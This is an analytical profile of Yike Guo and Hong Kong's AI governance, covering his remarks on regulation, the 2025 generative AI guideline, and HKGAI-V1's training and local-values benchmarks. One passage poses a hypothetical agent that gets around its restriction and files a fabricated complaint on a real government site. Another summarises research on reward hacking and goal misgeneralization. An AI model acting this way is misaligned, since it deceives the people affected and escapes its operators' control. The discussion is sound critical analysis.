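# Yike Guo on AI safety, regulation and governance in Hong Kong

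## Who Yike Guo is and where he has spoken

Yike Guo (郭毅可, also written Guo Yike) is a computer scientist and the provost, or chief academic officer, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He also directs the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), a government-funded laboratory that builds language models for the city. Since becoming provost in December 2022, he has commented publicly on AI risk, international regulation, adapting models to local law and values, and Hong Kong's place between China and the West. Most of these comments are short, often a few sentences in an interview or a launch speech, so it matters who was asking and what Guo was there to promote.

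Guo earned a first degree in computing science at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1985 and a doctorate at Imperial College London in 1994. He became a full professor at Imperial in 2002 and the founding director of its Data Science Institute in 2014, according to his official biography, HKUST's *Meet the Provost*. A television listing, The Standard's *Friday Beyond Spotlights Professor Guo Yike AI The Next Frontier*, gives his time at Imperial as 33 years. In 2020 he moved to Hong Kong Baptist University as vice-president for research and development, and then to HKUST. He researches machine learning and data mining for scientific use, with applications from chemistry and healthcare to finance and art. The biography does not list AI safety among his fields. He is a fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him an international member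 in November 2025.

Guo arrived at HKUST at about the same time as ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, while other universities were banning the chatbot, he oversaw its adoption and encouraged lecturers to include it in their lesson plans (Times Higher Education, *AI pioneer*, 2023). HKUST also made its own version of ChatGPT for staff and students. Until then, his best-known Hong Kong project was a 2022 performance with an AI choir, a media artist and dancers. He told the state-owned newspaper China Daily that the choir's voice recognition technology later went into an HKGAI tool for transcribing meetings (Lu Wanqing, *Codebreakers of tomorrow*, 2025).

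### HKGAI and why the government wanted it

Sun Dong, Hong Kong's Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, gave the official account of the centre's origin at a launch in February 2025. He said the government acted because ChatGPT had appeared but was not open to Hong Kong. It held seminars with local experts and research teams, and within a few months it set up HKGAI, led by HKUST with four other local universities and some overseas institutions taking part. In these remarks, reported in Our China Story's *Hong Kong unveils its first homegrown AI model* (2025), Sun gave access as the motive, not safety. ChatGPT was unavailable because OpenAI leaves Hong Kong off its list of supported places. In mid-2024 the company moved to block developers' traffic from unlisted places, including mainland China and Hong Kong, as Yiwen Lu describes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*.

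Guo dates the centre's founding to October 2023 in gmt8press' *Guo Yi Ke* (2026), a report of one of his talks, while HKUST dates his directorship from 2024. The centre belongs to InnoHK, a government programme of research laboratories. InnoHK's *Hong Kong Generative AI Research & Development Center* lists eight work packages. Four cover the general technology of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications), and the rest cover medicine, law, multilingual content and speech. It then lists research on "ethics, safety, and governance" as additional work. The medical package includes a commitment to ethics and patient privacy, but none of the eight has safety as its main subject.

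InnoHK's description gives no budget. The largest private sum on record is HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), which the Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and the property developer Sino Group gave in March 2025, mainly for computing power and staff to bring a mobile app to residents. The government funds the centre and is also its first user. Civil servants began trying its tools in mid-2024, and by Guo's count about 20,000 were taking part a year later.

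HKGAI-V1, the model that Sun was launching, is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Training one from nothing takes a great deal of data and computing power. It is cheaper to start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that others can run and alter it. HKGAI started from a model by DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Press reports call the DeepSeek model "open-source", a looser term. HKGAI then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on data the team chose. The fine-tuning was "full-parameter", so all of the model's parameters could change.

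Alignment usually means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values, but Guo tends to use the word in a more local sense. When he unveiled HKGAI-V3 in June 2026, he spoke of a model "aligned with local regulations and societal values", in a press release that Finet's *Agentic Hong Kong* (2026) reproduces.

### Hong Kong's rules on AI

Hong Kong has no general AI law as of early December 2026. Researchers at the Legislative Council (立法會, 2025) noted in February 2025 that existing ordinances address some of the risks, such as invasion of privacy, and that critics find this protection insufficient and want a dedicated statute. Legislators had passed a motion in November 2024 urging the government to study a legal framework. The government has preferred guidance. In *Speech by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy*, Cheung (2026) described a flexible, risk-based framework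 instead of "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation".

Several bodies issue that guidance, and slides in the Digital Policy Office's *新興網絡威脅與人工智能治理* list the main documents:

- The Digital Policy Office itself keeps an Ethical AI Framework, which dates from 2021, and in April 2025 it added a guideline on generative AI.
- The Privacy Commissioner published a model framework in June 2024 for organisations that buy and use AI.
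- The government issued a policy statement on AI in financial markets in October 2024.

HKGAI helped draft this guidance. AALCO-HKRAC (2025), an arbitration centre in the city, noted in April 2025 that HKGAI had published a draft "Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Guideline". Guo's centre was drafting guidance for the kind of product it makes. There is a similar overlap at the new Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute, which is to develop AI standards and offer safety assessments. Its board chairman, Harry Shum, also chairs the council of HKUST.

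The Legislative Council's researchers name the mainland and the European Union among the few places with legislation specifically for AI risks. *Governing the Future*, a Digital Policy Office presentation (Chan, 2025), lists two of the mainland's instruments, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services and the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content. A company offering a chatbot on the mainland must therefore follow rules written for that kind of service, whereas in Hong Kong general statutes apply, supplemented by official guidance.

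This may be about to change. gmt8press reported that on 6 March 2026 the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, convened a meeting to set up a cross-departmental group on the legal framework for AI. In June Lam said that harmful uses, such as deepfake fraud, might need legislation, while guidelines or public education could deal with other areas (香港中通社, *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能*, 2026). In September the Chief Executive's policy address set out a seven-part strategy on AI risk, including AI-assisted crime, the protection of minors and liability for accidents that AI products cause. The Digital Policy Office will also demand strict declarations about any AI product the government buys, according to 香港政府新聞網's *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026). 陳 (2026) reported in *林定國：法改會檢視AI色情及詐騙罪案法律* that open recruitment for an AI commissioner would begin in the second quarter of 2027.

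A coordinating group under the Chief Secretary held its first meeting in November, according to 东方财富网's *香港召开AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议* (2026). 陳 (2026) noted in *孫東赴烏鎮峰會推AI發展策略* that Sun Dong promised the same month a guideline for 2027 on the safe management of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. HKGAI now promotes itself on such a system. By 2 December, Lam said, officials had given more than 600 existing laws a first review and the government was considering new legislation or amendments. The mainland business outlet 界面 reported this in *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026), drawing on a speech at a forum that HKUST co-hosted.

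### The record

The following outline draws on HKUST's lists of its provost's media appearances, along with the interviews and launch material. It also uses HKUST's notice for a lunchtime talk, *ChatGPT* (2023), and an interview that EDUtech_talks published before an education conference.

| Date | Venue | Language | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Talk, "ChatGPT – Opportunity or Threat?", at HKUST's business school | English notice | Announcement only |
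| September 2023 | 雷峰网, a technology site, on HKUST's list | Chinese | Interview |
| October 2023 | The Times and Times Higher Education | English | Interviews on AI in education |
| December 2023 | Hong Kong Trade Development Council | English | Mostly paraphrase |
| August 2024 | Global Times, in two entries on HKUST's site | English article; Chinese interview | Comments on AI talent and young people |
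| 2024 | EDUtech_talks | English | Interview on AI tools and their regulation |
| July 2025 | China Daily, by Lu Wanqing | English | Long interview, many direct quotations |
| January 2026 | WAIC UP!, a conference at Hong Kong Science Park | English report | Paraphrase throughout |
| June 2026 | Launch of HKGAI-V3 | English press release | One long prepared quotation |

The trade council's article, HKTDC's *AI works wonders in Hong Kong*, matters most for regulation, but it offers thin evidence of Guo's views. It says there was a need for tight international regulation, but that sentence is the writer's, and the only direct quotation on the subject is a comparison with accounting. The council exists to promote Hong Kong business, and the article is mainly about the city's strength in AI. In his interviews with the education press, Guo discusses subjects he knows well as a provost, but mostly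 teaching.

Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, asked for his views on careers in August 2024. In the first of its two pieces he discussed how to succeed in the field, and in the second, which HKUST (2024) lists as an exclusive interview, he stressed the role of young people in AI development. China Daily quotes him far more than any other English source. Its interview is friendly and covers HKGAI's progress more than governance, though he also discusses consent and privacy in gathering training data.

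A report paraphrasing Guo's January 2026 talk has him listing "self-trained large language models" among the things HKGAI built from scratch, but HKGAI-V1 began as a DeepSeek model. He might have meant the centre's earlier work, since it had a first model of its own in the first half of 2024, or the phrase might be a translator's. Without a transcript, it would be unfair to hold Guo to the wording. The June 2026 quotation is more reliable because HKGAI issued it, but it is promotional text for a launch.

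Signed writing by Guo would be better evidence than any of this, but there is almost none. HKUST lists one column by him, on OpenAI's suspension of service in China, without giving a date or outlet. No signed op-ed by him on AI safety or regulation is known. He also does not always speak for his university on the subject. HKUST hosted an international forum on AI governance with Tsinghua in December 2023, and again on 2 December 2026 with the National University of Singapore as a third partner. Shum speaks for HKUST in 谢's (2026) report on the forum for the state news agency Xinhua, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, and Guo does not appear in it.

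Guo's two posts give him a stake in much of what he talks about. As provost, he promotes a university that wants to be a place where governments and researchers meet to discuss AI. As director of HKGAI, he is responsible for a publicly funded product that civil servants test. He told China Daily that government leadership was "the best, most cost-effective, most goal-oriented, and fastest" path for Hong Kong's AI, and a director in his position could hardly say otherwise. His reasons, which can be judged on their merits, were that officials have well-defined tasks to test a model on and that profit does not skew their feedback. His remarks on local values and compliance need the same care, since localisation is what HKGAI offers that larger developers do not.

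## AI risk and the case for international regulation

Guo argues for regulating AI in a few lines of an interview with Hong Kong's trade council. The article promotes an AI governance forum on his campus, and HKUST's list of his media appearances dates the interview to 9 December 2023, the forum's second day.

HKTDC's writer raises two fears. One is that machines will take the jobs of creative and knowledge workers. The other comes from the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, in which super-intelligent machines kill or enslave people. Guo's reply to what the writer calls "security fears" has three steps:

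1. AI is a powerful tool.
2. People can misuse any tool, including this one.
3. AI therefore needs tight international regulation.

The third step is in the writer's words, but Guo's next remark makes little sense unless he agreed with it. These premises don't fully support the conclusion, since people also misuse kitchen knives and nobody proposes a treaty about them. Justifying international rules also requires showing that AI can do serious harm that crosses borders, so that one country's law cannot contain it. This is plausible, as the forum's topics included disinformation and fraud, which people can easily run from abroad. But Guo does not make this argument in the interview.

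His reply also doesn't address the film scenario of machines acting against people, because he talked about people misusing machines instead. His first premise, that AI is only a tool, would rule the scenario out, but he gave no argument for it, though the writer may have shortened his answer. His own forecasts make that premise harder to accept. In the same interview he expected AI's workings to come closer to natural human thought within five years. Two months earlier he had told Times Higher Education that a scholar would soon be able to propose a view to a machine that "has a view" of its own. Such a system could still count as a tool if it acted only when asked, as most systems did in 2023.

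### The accounting comparison

"We have international regulations for accounting," Guo told HKTDC, "but AI is far more complex than accounting." He implies that AI's greater complexity makes international rules even more necessary. Complexity is a weak reason, though, since it also makes rules harder to write. Accounting has international rules mainly because investors in one country rely on accounts from another. AI is roughly similar, since people in one country use models trained by companies in another.

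The comparison with accounting is more useful for showing what a working system needs. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body based in London, writes standards that most countries require or allow for listed companies. The United States keeps its own standards for domestic companies. Outside auditors check each company's accounts, and national regulators punish companies and auditors who break the rules. The board cannot compel anyone to use its standards, which bind companies only in countries that adopt them.

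AI has some of this:

- **Standards.** There are many, and no single set has comparable acceptance. The mainland issued three national standards in 2025 on training data, data annotation and the security of generative AI services. Singapore publishes its own voluntary frameworks, and the International Organization for Standardization has a standard for how organisations manage AI.
- **Auditors.** Companies can hire people to test a model, but an accountant checks figures against an agreed rule, and AI testers have no equally settled measure of safety. Speakers at a session of the 2023 forum strongly agreed that evaluations were important and also pointed to the limits of current methods, according to Concordia AI (2023), the AI safety organisation that chaired it.
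- **Enforcement.** This exists in places. The European Union's AI Act also covers outside companies that serve users in the EU, and the mainland has had binding measures on generative AI services since August 2023. The United States has no single federal AI law.

AI most clearly lacks a common international standard, which is the subject of Guo's comparison. Accounting's history suggests that one will take a long time to establish. Professional bodies from several countries founded the board's predecessor in 1973, and the European Union made the standards compulsory for listed companies only in 2005. HKTDC's writer acknowledges that regulating AI would be difficult and lengthy. Some participants in the forum session also warned against "anchoring too hard on institutional analogies", as Concordia AI put it. They were discussing international governance in general, but the warning fits the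 accounting comparison well, because a regulator of AI has to judge what a system might do next, whereas a company's accounts describe a past year.

### Horses, drivers and lawyers

Guo responded more directly to the fear about jobs, telling HKTDC that AI would make human work better and easier without replacing it. People who once carried loads became drivers of horse-drawn carts and then of trucks, which replaced the horses but not the drivers.

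He used the image again in August 2024, when Global Times asked about HKGAI's applications. He described a legal system that might one day discuss a dispute with a client as a lawyer would, and admitted that this would challenge lawyers. When the car arrived, he said in Chinese, the coachman disappeared and the driver was born. He did not expect mass redundancies among lawyers, but said they would have to do what machines cannot, and that new occupations would appear.

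The 2024 version is more candid about what the change means for workers. In the 2023 version the driver keeps his job and changes vehicles, whereas in the 2024 version the coachman's trade disappears and another replaces it, with no guarantee that he gets the new job.

Both versions assume that a person stays in control. The engine replaced the horse but left the steering to a human, whereas AI can take over the steering as well. The government guideline on generative AI that Guo later helped write lists self-driving vehicles among the uses of AI agents. His advice to lawyers also assumes that there are things machines will remain unable to do. In an October 2023 interview with Times Higher Education, he named judgement as a human strength but also said that the day when AI has a form of "common sense" was "not far away". If that forecast is right, there will be less work that only lawyers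 can do. Guo could still be right that new occupations will appear, as they often have, but one example from the history of transport is weak evidence.

### The 2023 forum and later appearances

The trade council interview arose from the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, held on 8 and 9 December 2023. Its theme was a global framework for AI governance. A Tsinghua University institute had organised earlier forums, beginning in 2020, with support from United Nations agencies. The 2023 forum was the first held in Hong Kong, and HKUST co-hosted it. HKUST counted more than 50 invited experts, officials and executives, and about 400 people attended the first day.

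In the forum's booklet, HKUST (2023) listed "the safety and controllability of such powerful models" among the open problems, alongside privacy, liability and disinformation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI, gave a keynote on managing its risks. A session on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, took up most of the second afternoon. In that session, Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua argued for governing models throughout their life cycle and included existential risks among the dangers to manage. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little. Concordia AI reported a consensus that frontier risks could not be ignored even if they were speculative.

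Guo was secretary-general of the organising committee and gave a short introduction on the first morning. He also signed a research agreement with Peng Cheng Laboratory. HKUST's account quotes the government minister, its own president and council chairman, and two leaders of Tsinghua, but not Guo. During the frontier session, he was scheduled to speak in another room for 15 minutes on AI for sustainable development. His session dealt with whether AI would advance or set back the United Nations' development goals, according to the Tsinghua SDG Institute's *Risks and Opportunities*. The timetable is weak evidence of his opinions, but the forum produced no published statement by Guo on frontier risk.

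He was clearer at a governance forum in Shanghai in July 2024, where his digital avatar delivered a video speech. "We need to establish international institutional frameworks and regulations to standardize data security," he said, as quoted in Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024). He also wanted countries to share their experience. This is his firmest call for international rules in his own words, but it is narrower than the one in the trade council article because it concerns data. At the same event, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao called for urgent regulation of very large models, a concern that Guo's proposal would not necessarily address.

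Guo regularly appears at AI governance events, mostly as a host. In October 2025 he opened a forum on generative AI governance and culture at HKUST, where the speakers included the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, and the Privacy Commissioner, Ada Chung. The programme, in the HKUST Media Intelligence Research Center's *High-Level Forum on Generative AI Governance and Cultural Co-Creation* (2025), lists a welcome address by Guo and his share of a 20-minute slot for "opening perspectives", but does not include the text of either. A programme from Cyberport, the government-owned technology park, gives only the title of a talk, "Trustworthy AI - A Perspective by HKGAI".

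### ChatGPT at HKUST

Guo's handling of risk at HKUST, which he helps run, is better documented. In 2023 the university gave teaching staff full authority to set their own rules on ChatGPT. Eunice Lam reported in The Standard that other local universities were stricter. The Chinese University required students to get permission before using AI tools for assignments. The University of Hong Kong and Baptist University accepted their use but considered it plagiarism to present the output as original work. Guo said the aim was "how to make humans more clever", and he wanted students to engage with the chatbot instead of leaving their coursework to it.

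The main risk was cheating, and HKUST dealt with it by changing the tests. Guo told Times Higher Education that teachers had to set questions that AI could not easily answer. The business school replaced essay-style exam questions with debates that tested students' reasoning. Lecturers with doubts could keep the tool out of their courses. Within months, he said, worries about cheating and misuse had "faded away". He gave no figures, and the worries may have faded because people had grown used to the problem.

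The tool argument is most persuasive here, where the people closest to the work decide how to use the tool and the institution adapts around it. This is far from tight international regulation, but the two positions are compatible if the right level of control depends on the harm. A badly designed exam hurts one class and the lecturer can fix it next term, whereas nobody has comparable authority over AI-assisted fraud across borders. Guo has not drawn this distinction, but he needs something like it to hold both views.

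### The 2025 guideline

The longest text on AI governance with Guo's name on it is the generative AI guideline that the Digital Policy Office published on 15 April 2025 for developers, service providers and users. According to the Hong Kong Government's press release, the office commissioned HKGAI to research and propose the guideline, and issued it after considering the centre's findings. The *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (December 2025 version) names Guo and two HKGAI colleagues, Sirui Han and Hongying Huang, as lead authors. Guo put his name to the whole document, but it would be wrong to attribute any particular sentence to him.

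The guideline sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk:

| Tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that harm people or threaten their safety; subliminal manipulation | Full ban, with legal liability for developing or deploying the system |
| High | Medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles | Formal assessment, a human in the loop, real-time monitoring |
| Limited | Recruitment tools, educational AI | Openness about the system, a way for users to opt out, yearly audits |
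| Low | Spam filters, creative tools | The developer certifies its own system |

The guideline is not legally binding, although it uses the words "ban" and "liability". The law firm DLA Piper's *Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) describes it as non-binding and notes that its tiers resemble the European Union's. HSF Kramer, another law firm, calls it voluntary. The European Union prohibits systems in its top tier and penalises violations, whereas a system in Hong Kong's top tier is illegal only if it breaks some other law.

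The tiers also depend on a system's use, which makes them awkward for a developer of general-purpose models. The same language model could be low risk when it writes poems and high risk when it helps a doctor. The top tier's label, "existential threats", is imprecise. In AI safety debates, the phrase usually refers to human extinction or something close to it, but the guideline's examples include manipulative software.

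The guideline recommends that developers face independent audits from the development stage onwards, covering risks such as inaccuracy, bias, harmful output and breaches of privacy. High-risk content such as deepfakes should carry watermarks that users cannot remove. Guo's centre, HKGAI, is itself a developer as the guideline uses the term, so it has recommended outside audits of its own work. The guideline is less consistent about who is responsible for mistakes. One passage makes developers and providers, "not users", responsible for accuracy, while a later one makes whoever spreads AI-generated content ultimately responsible for it.

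All this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 call for tight regulation. The guideline's appendix warns against "excessive regulation" and favours industry self-regulation and supervised trials for some applications, partly to keep Hong Kong attractive to international investors. When a city keeps its rules light to compete for investment, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and this competition is one of the best arguments for an international minimum. A defender of Guo could say that strict global rules and flexible local ones belong at different levels, but the guideline makes Hong Kong part of that competition.

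The legal review that the government began in March 2026 may lead to firmer rules. Sun Dong said in April that officials were exploring dedicated AI legislation (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong exploring specific AI legislation in legal-framework review*). But the name of the working group behind the review describes its task as reviewing legislation "to Support Wider Application of AI", according to the government news service's *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026).

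### Agents and the limits of the tool argument

In its guideline, the Digital Policy Office tells users that generative AI is "our tool and assistant, not a replacement for us". It briefly describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and take actions. The section on human oversight offers two arrangements, one in which human judgement complements the AI and one in which people make the decisions with the AI's help, but neither fits an agent that works largely alone.

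Guo's remarks in 2026 go further than the guideline. In his January talk he said AI was moving on from conversational tools, in gmt8press' paraphrase, and that HKGAI was studying how agents might identify themselves, make transactions, work together and be governed. In March the centre presented what it called the world's first governed network of agents. "AI agents must possess social identities to coexist with humans," Guo said there, as quoted in The Star's *HKGAI to launch world’s first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). He argued that existing legal and social frameworks were made only for humans. His HKUST colleague Zhang Yonggang added that without such an identity nobody could define the limits of an agent's authority, and so control it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had by then drawn scrutiny in China over security and access to data.

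Guo overstates the premise about law, which has long dealt with companies as well as people. The proposal can be read in two ways. An agent's identity could work like a car's number plate, which lets the police find the owner but gives the car no social standing. This reading is consistent with the argument that AI is a tool. However, the terms "social identities" and "coexist" suggest something closer to a participant in society, which is harder to reconcile with that argument.

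Suppose a company sets an AI agent to check that online forms work and restricts it to practice pages. The pages fail to load. To finish the task, the agent gets around the restriction and files a made-up complaint on a real government website.

Nobody in this case sets out to misuse the agent, so a rule against misuse would not cover it. The tool argument still holds if it allows for accidents, such as brake failure, but then regulation has to cover testing and containment as well as the conduct of users. Guo's identity scheme would help with part of the problem, because a government website that could recognise an AI agent could refuse its complaints, and officials could trace them more quickly. Limits on an agent's authority work if something outside the agent enforces them, but they work much less well if they depend on the cooperation of an agent that will go around a restriction to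 finish its task. This matters more the longer an agent runs unattended, and by June HKGAI was promoting HKGAI-V3 with a 28-hour run.

### Loss of control, licensing and a slowdown

Guo is not known to have commented publicly on licensing AI developers or slowing AI development. His closest known comment on loss of control came in a 2023 television interview, which The Standard introduced with the worry that AI programs were getting out of control and surpassing human intelligence. In the newspaper's paraphrase, Guo answered that AI is one of civilisation's most amazing technical advances and "definitely something good and not evil". He looked forward to human and machine intelligence that could "communicate, appreciate and enjoy each other".

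This answer does not address the fear of losing control of AI. People with that fear rarely think AI is evil. They think a capable system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that the makers might be unable to stop it. This can happen even when the makers mean well. However, the programme was a light talk show, and a short newspaper summary may have left out a better answer.

The headline of his September 2023 interview with the technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) was about research priorities: a machine that can ask questions matters far more than a copy of ChatGPT. He is also a named author of a survey of research on alignment, a field in which loss of control is a central concern. His public remarks on risk, however, are limited to misuse, data security and, since 2026, the identity of agents.

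## Alignment as fitting a model to Hong Kong's values

Guo co-authored two papers that use "alignment" for different problems. The first, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), surveys research on alignment in the usual, general sense and sets four goals for it: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Most of its 24 authors were at Peking University, and Guo is listed 23rd, so the survey is weak evidence of his own views.

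Much of the survey concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal. In "reward hacking", a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. In "goal misgeneralization", it learns a goal that matched the right one only during training. In one example, a system was trained on a video game to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Ji and colleagues also describe how such failures in very capable systems could end with people losing control of their future.

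Guo is the corresponding author of the second paper, *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an effort to build a model whose answers fit Hong Kong's law, languages and social norms. This regional alignment uses many of the same techniques as general alignment, and HKGAI took some of its methods from researchers who had worked on the survey. But success at one doesn't ensure success at the other, since an agent that speaks flawless Cantonese could still get around a restriction to finish its task.

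### The "localized Turing Test"

Guo explained the regional goal most fully to Lu in July 2025. He wanted HKGAI-V1 to pass a "localized Turing Test", in which people would find its answers virtually indistinguishable from those of Hong Kong residents. If someone asks for fashion advice, for example, the model should recommend "Hong Kong chic". He also wanted its answers on food, housing, marriage, healthcare and education to reflect "the common sense and values of the public within the city".

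This works well for fashion and slang, where the main aim is to sound local. It works less well for healthcare, because common sense about illness is often wrong and patients need correct answers more than typical ones. Residents disagree with each other about housing and marriage, so whoever runs the test must decide which resident the model should resemble. A model could pass the test by sounding like one age group or political camp.

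The test also needs data on "what it means to be a Hong Kong person", as Guo put it. He named local news reports and social media as sources, and said HKGAI was sharing data with some newsrooms but might have difficulty getting certain material. He accepted that developers must show they are entitled to collect data and must get the owners' full permission. To avoid privacy problems, his team was also generating synthetic data, artificial records with no connection to real people.

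Synthetic data protects privacy, but it's a poor source of knowledge about residents. A program that generates data about Hong Kongers can only draw on what it has already learned about them, and any errors go into the next round of training. Guo also said that people across society might be more willing to give good data to a non-profit project led by the government. That depends on how much they trust the government, so people who distrust it may be underrepresented in the data.

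### How HKGAI trained the model

HKGAI-V1 has 685 billion parameters. The team released it little more than a month after it began adapting DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Xinhua's 谢. Han and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The team carried out full-parameter fine-tuning on a DeepSeek model.
2. It assembled questions and answers on local values, mathematics, coding and science, and local annotators corrected the answers.
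3. It trained a second model, HKValue-Aligner, to make similar corrections. This let the team produce far more corrected answers than people could write.
4. It used pairs of better and worse answers to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trained HKGAI-V1 to earn higher scores.
5. It connected the model to a retrieval system, which looks up documents and web pages before answering. This system also checks questions and draft answers against safety rules.

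The fourth step is where disagreement among residents can disappear. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. For answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73% for the higher-scoring answer. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the original model gives each answer half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a perfectly trained model would give A about 98% of the time. Han and colleagues don't report the weight they used, but with any small weight, the model would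 nearly always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. The alignment survey covers a related problem, that a single reward model may not capture the values of a diverse society well.

So it matters a lot who the annotators were. Han and colleagues call the number of question-and-answer pairs, the consistency of the annotation and the annotators' demographic profile "crucial design issues", but report none of them. They concede that the annotators' views "may not represent the full spectrum of opinions" in the city.

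For many everyday questions, none of this is controversial. 谢 describes a man of nearly 80 who asked HKChat, the public chatbot built on HKGAI's models, how to apply for an old-age allowance and got a list of the documents he needed. In HKGAI's own tests, HKGAI-V1 always replied in the right language when someone wrote in English or in simplified or traditional Chinese. With search switched on, it did so for 94.5% of questions in spoken Cantonese. On a test of knowledge about Hong Kong, it scored 81.4%, against 76.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, it scored 90.4, against 90.8 for DeepSeek-R1. These results support the modest claim that a general model can learn a good deal about a city without losing much else.

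On a safety benchmark called Beaver-zh-hk, which covers 14 general risks and 15 specific to the region, HKGAI-V1 scored 89 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70. This is the paper's best evidence that local training changed the model's behaviour, since it compares HKGAI-V1 with a DeepSeek model. However, the grader was GPT-4o, an odd choice for judging local safety because the paper also reports that ChatGPT, another OpenAI product, did very badly on Hong Kong's sensitive questions.

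### The adversarial test of local values

HKGAI also wrote its own test, the Adversarial HK Value Benchmark, which has 300 questions. For each question, the team set out opposing "safe" and "unsafe" viewpoints. It ran the test on HKGAI-V1, ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and human evaluators sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and stock refusals. The team didn't say which versions of ChatGPT and Kimi it used.

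| Type of question | Result | HKGAI-V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Hong Kong issues | Safe | 79% | 53% | 10.7% |
| | Stock refusal | 4% | 42% | 0.6% |
| | Unsafe | 17% | 5% | 88.7% |
| Attempts to trick the model | Safe | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| | Stock refusal | 15.5% | 29% | 29% |
| | Unsafe | 16.5% | 6% | 8% |
| Typical safety scenarios | Safe | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| | Stock refusal | 18% | 17% | 8% |
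| | Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Han and colleagues conclude that HKGAI-V1 did best on Hong Kong issues because it gave the most safe answers. However, its share of unsafe answers was 17%, compared with 5% for Kimi, which often refused to answer. A public information service has good reason to prefer a model that answers more often, but calling HKGAI-V1 simply "safer" leaves out its higher share of unsafe answers.

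HKGAI-V1 also did worst against attempts to trick it, giving unsafe answers more than twice as often as ChatGPT. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training on local values "may have created new attack surfaces". But they didn't run this test on the original DeepSeek model, so it's unclear whether the training caused the weakness or HKGAI-V1 inherited it. If the training did cause it, regional alignment made the model less safe in the general sense.

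### Working through a question

Han and colleagues don't print any of the 300 questions, but they define a safe answer as "ethical, neutral, compliant with PRC and HK laws" and an unsafe one as "controversial, risky, harmful". For example, a user might ask who was to blame for the unrest of 2019, when huge protests against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China grew into months of conflict with the police.

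- **The official line.** DeepSeek's chatbot blamed "a very small number of people with ulterior motives", Taipei Times (2025) reported. This answer is unlikely to break any law, but it isn't neutral.
- **A refusal.** The model suggests another subject. The evaluators would count this as a stock refusal, and the user learns nothing.
- **An account of the dispute.** The model explains the bill and the peaceful marches, describes violence by some protesters, and reports both the complaints about police conduct and the government's defence of it. This is the most neutral answer, but it is also full of controversy, which is one of the marks of an unsafe answer.
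- **A call to repeat the unrest.** This would be unsafe under almost any criteria.

The criteria could support either verdict on the third answer, so the evaluator has to choose. ChatGPT's score suggests that the evaluators may have been strict. They judged 88.7% of its answers on Hong Kong issues unsafe, but only 1% in typical safety scenarios, so its answers weren't generally dangerous. Perhaps many of its answers on Hong Kong were like the third one, or perhaps HKGAI designed the questions to draw out one-sided answers and ChatGPT gave them. Nobody outside the team can tell without seeing the questions and answers.

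HKGAI fixed the criteria in advance, and its evaluators applied them. The criteria refer to "PRC" law, which is surprising because most mainland laws don't apply in Hong Kong. The main exceptions are a few laws, including the 2020 national security law, that are listed in an annex to the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document. If the team meant only those laws, the criterion requires little more than compliance with local law. If it meant mainland law in general, a Hong Kong chatbot has to follow rules that don't bind Hong Kong residents. This broader reading would weaken the argument Guo made to Xinhua in October 2026, that Hong Kong was an excellent testing ground for "cultural value alignment" because its legal norms fit with international ones.

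The city's divisions also make neutrality hard to define. In the district council elections of November 2019, pro-democracy candidates won nearly three-fifths of the vote and pro-Beijing candidates won most of the rest. On the causes of the unrest, "the values of the public" were at least two sets of values. Since a chatbot can't adopt both, it could either describe both or adopt one, and Guo's aim of matching local opinion doesn't settle which it should do.

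### How the model handles political questions

HKGAI's second test of sensitive subjects had 100 questions about subjects such as social movements, political ideologies and freedom of expression. DeepSeek-V3 refused 56% of them, while HKGAI-V1 refused 13% without retrieval and none with it. The team classed every answer from the version with retrieval as positive or neutral, by which it meant accurate, culturally sensitive and unbiased.

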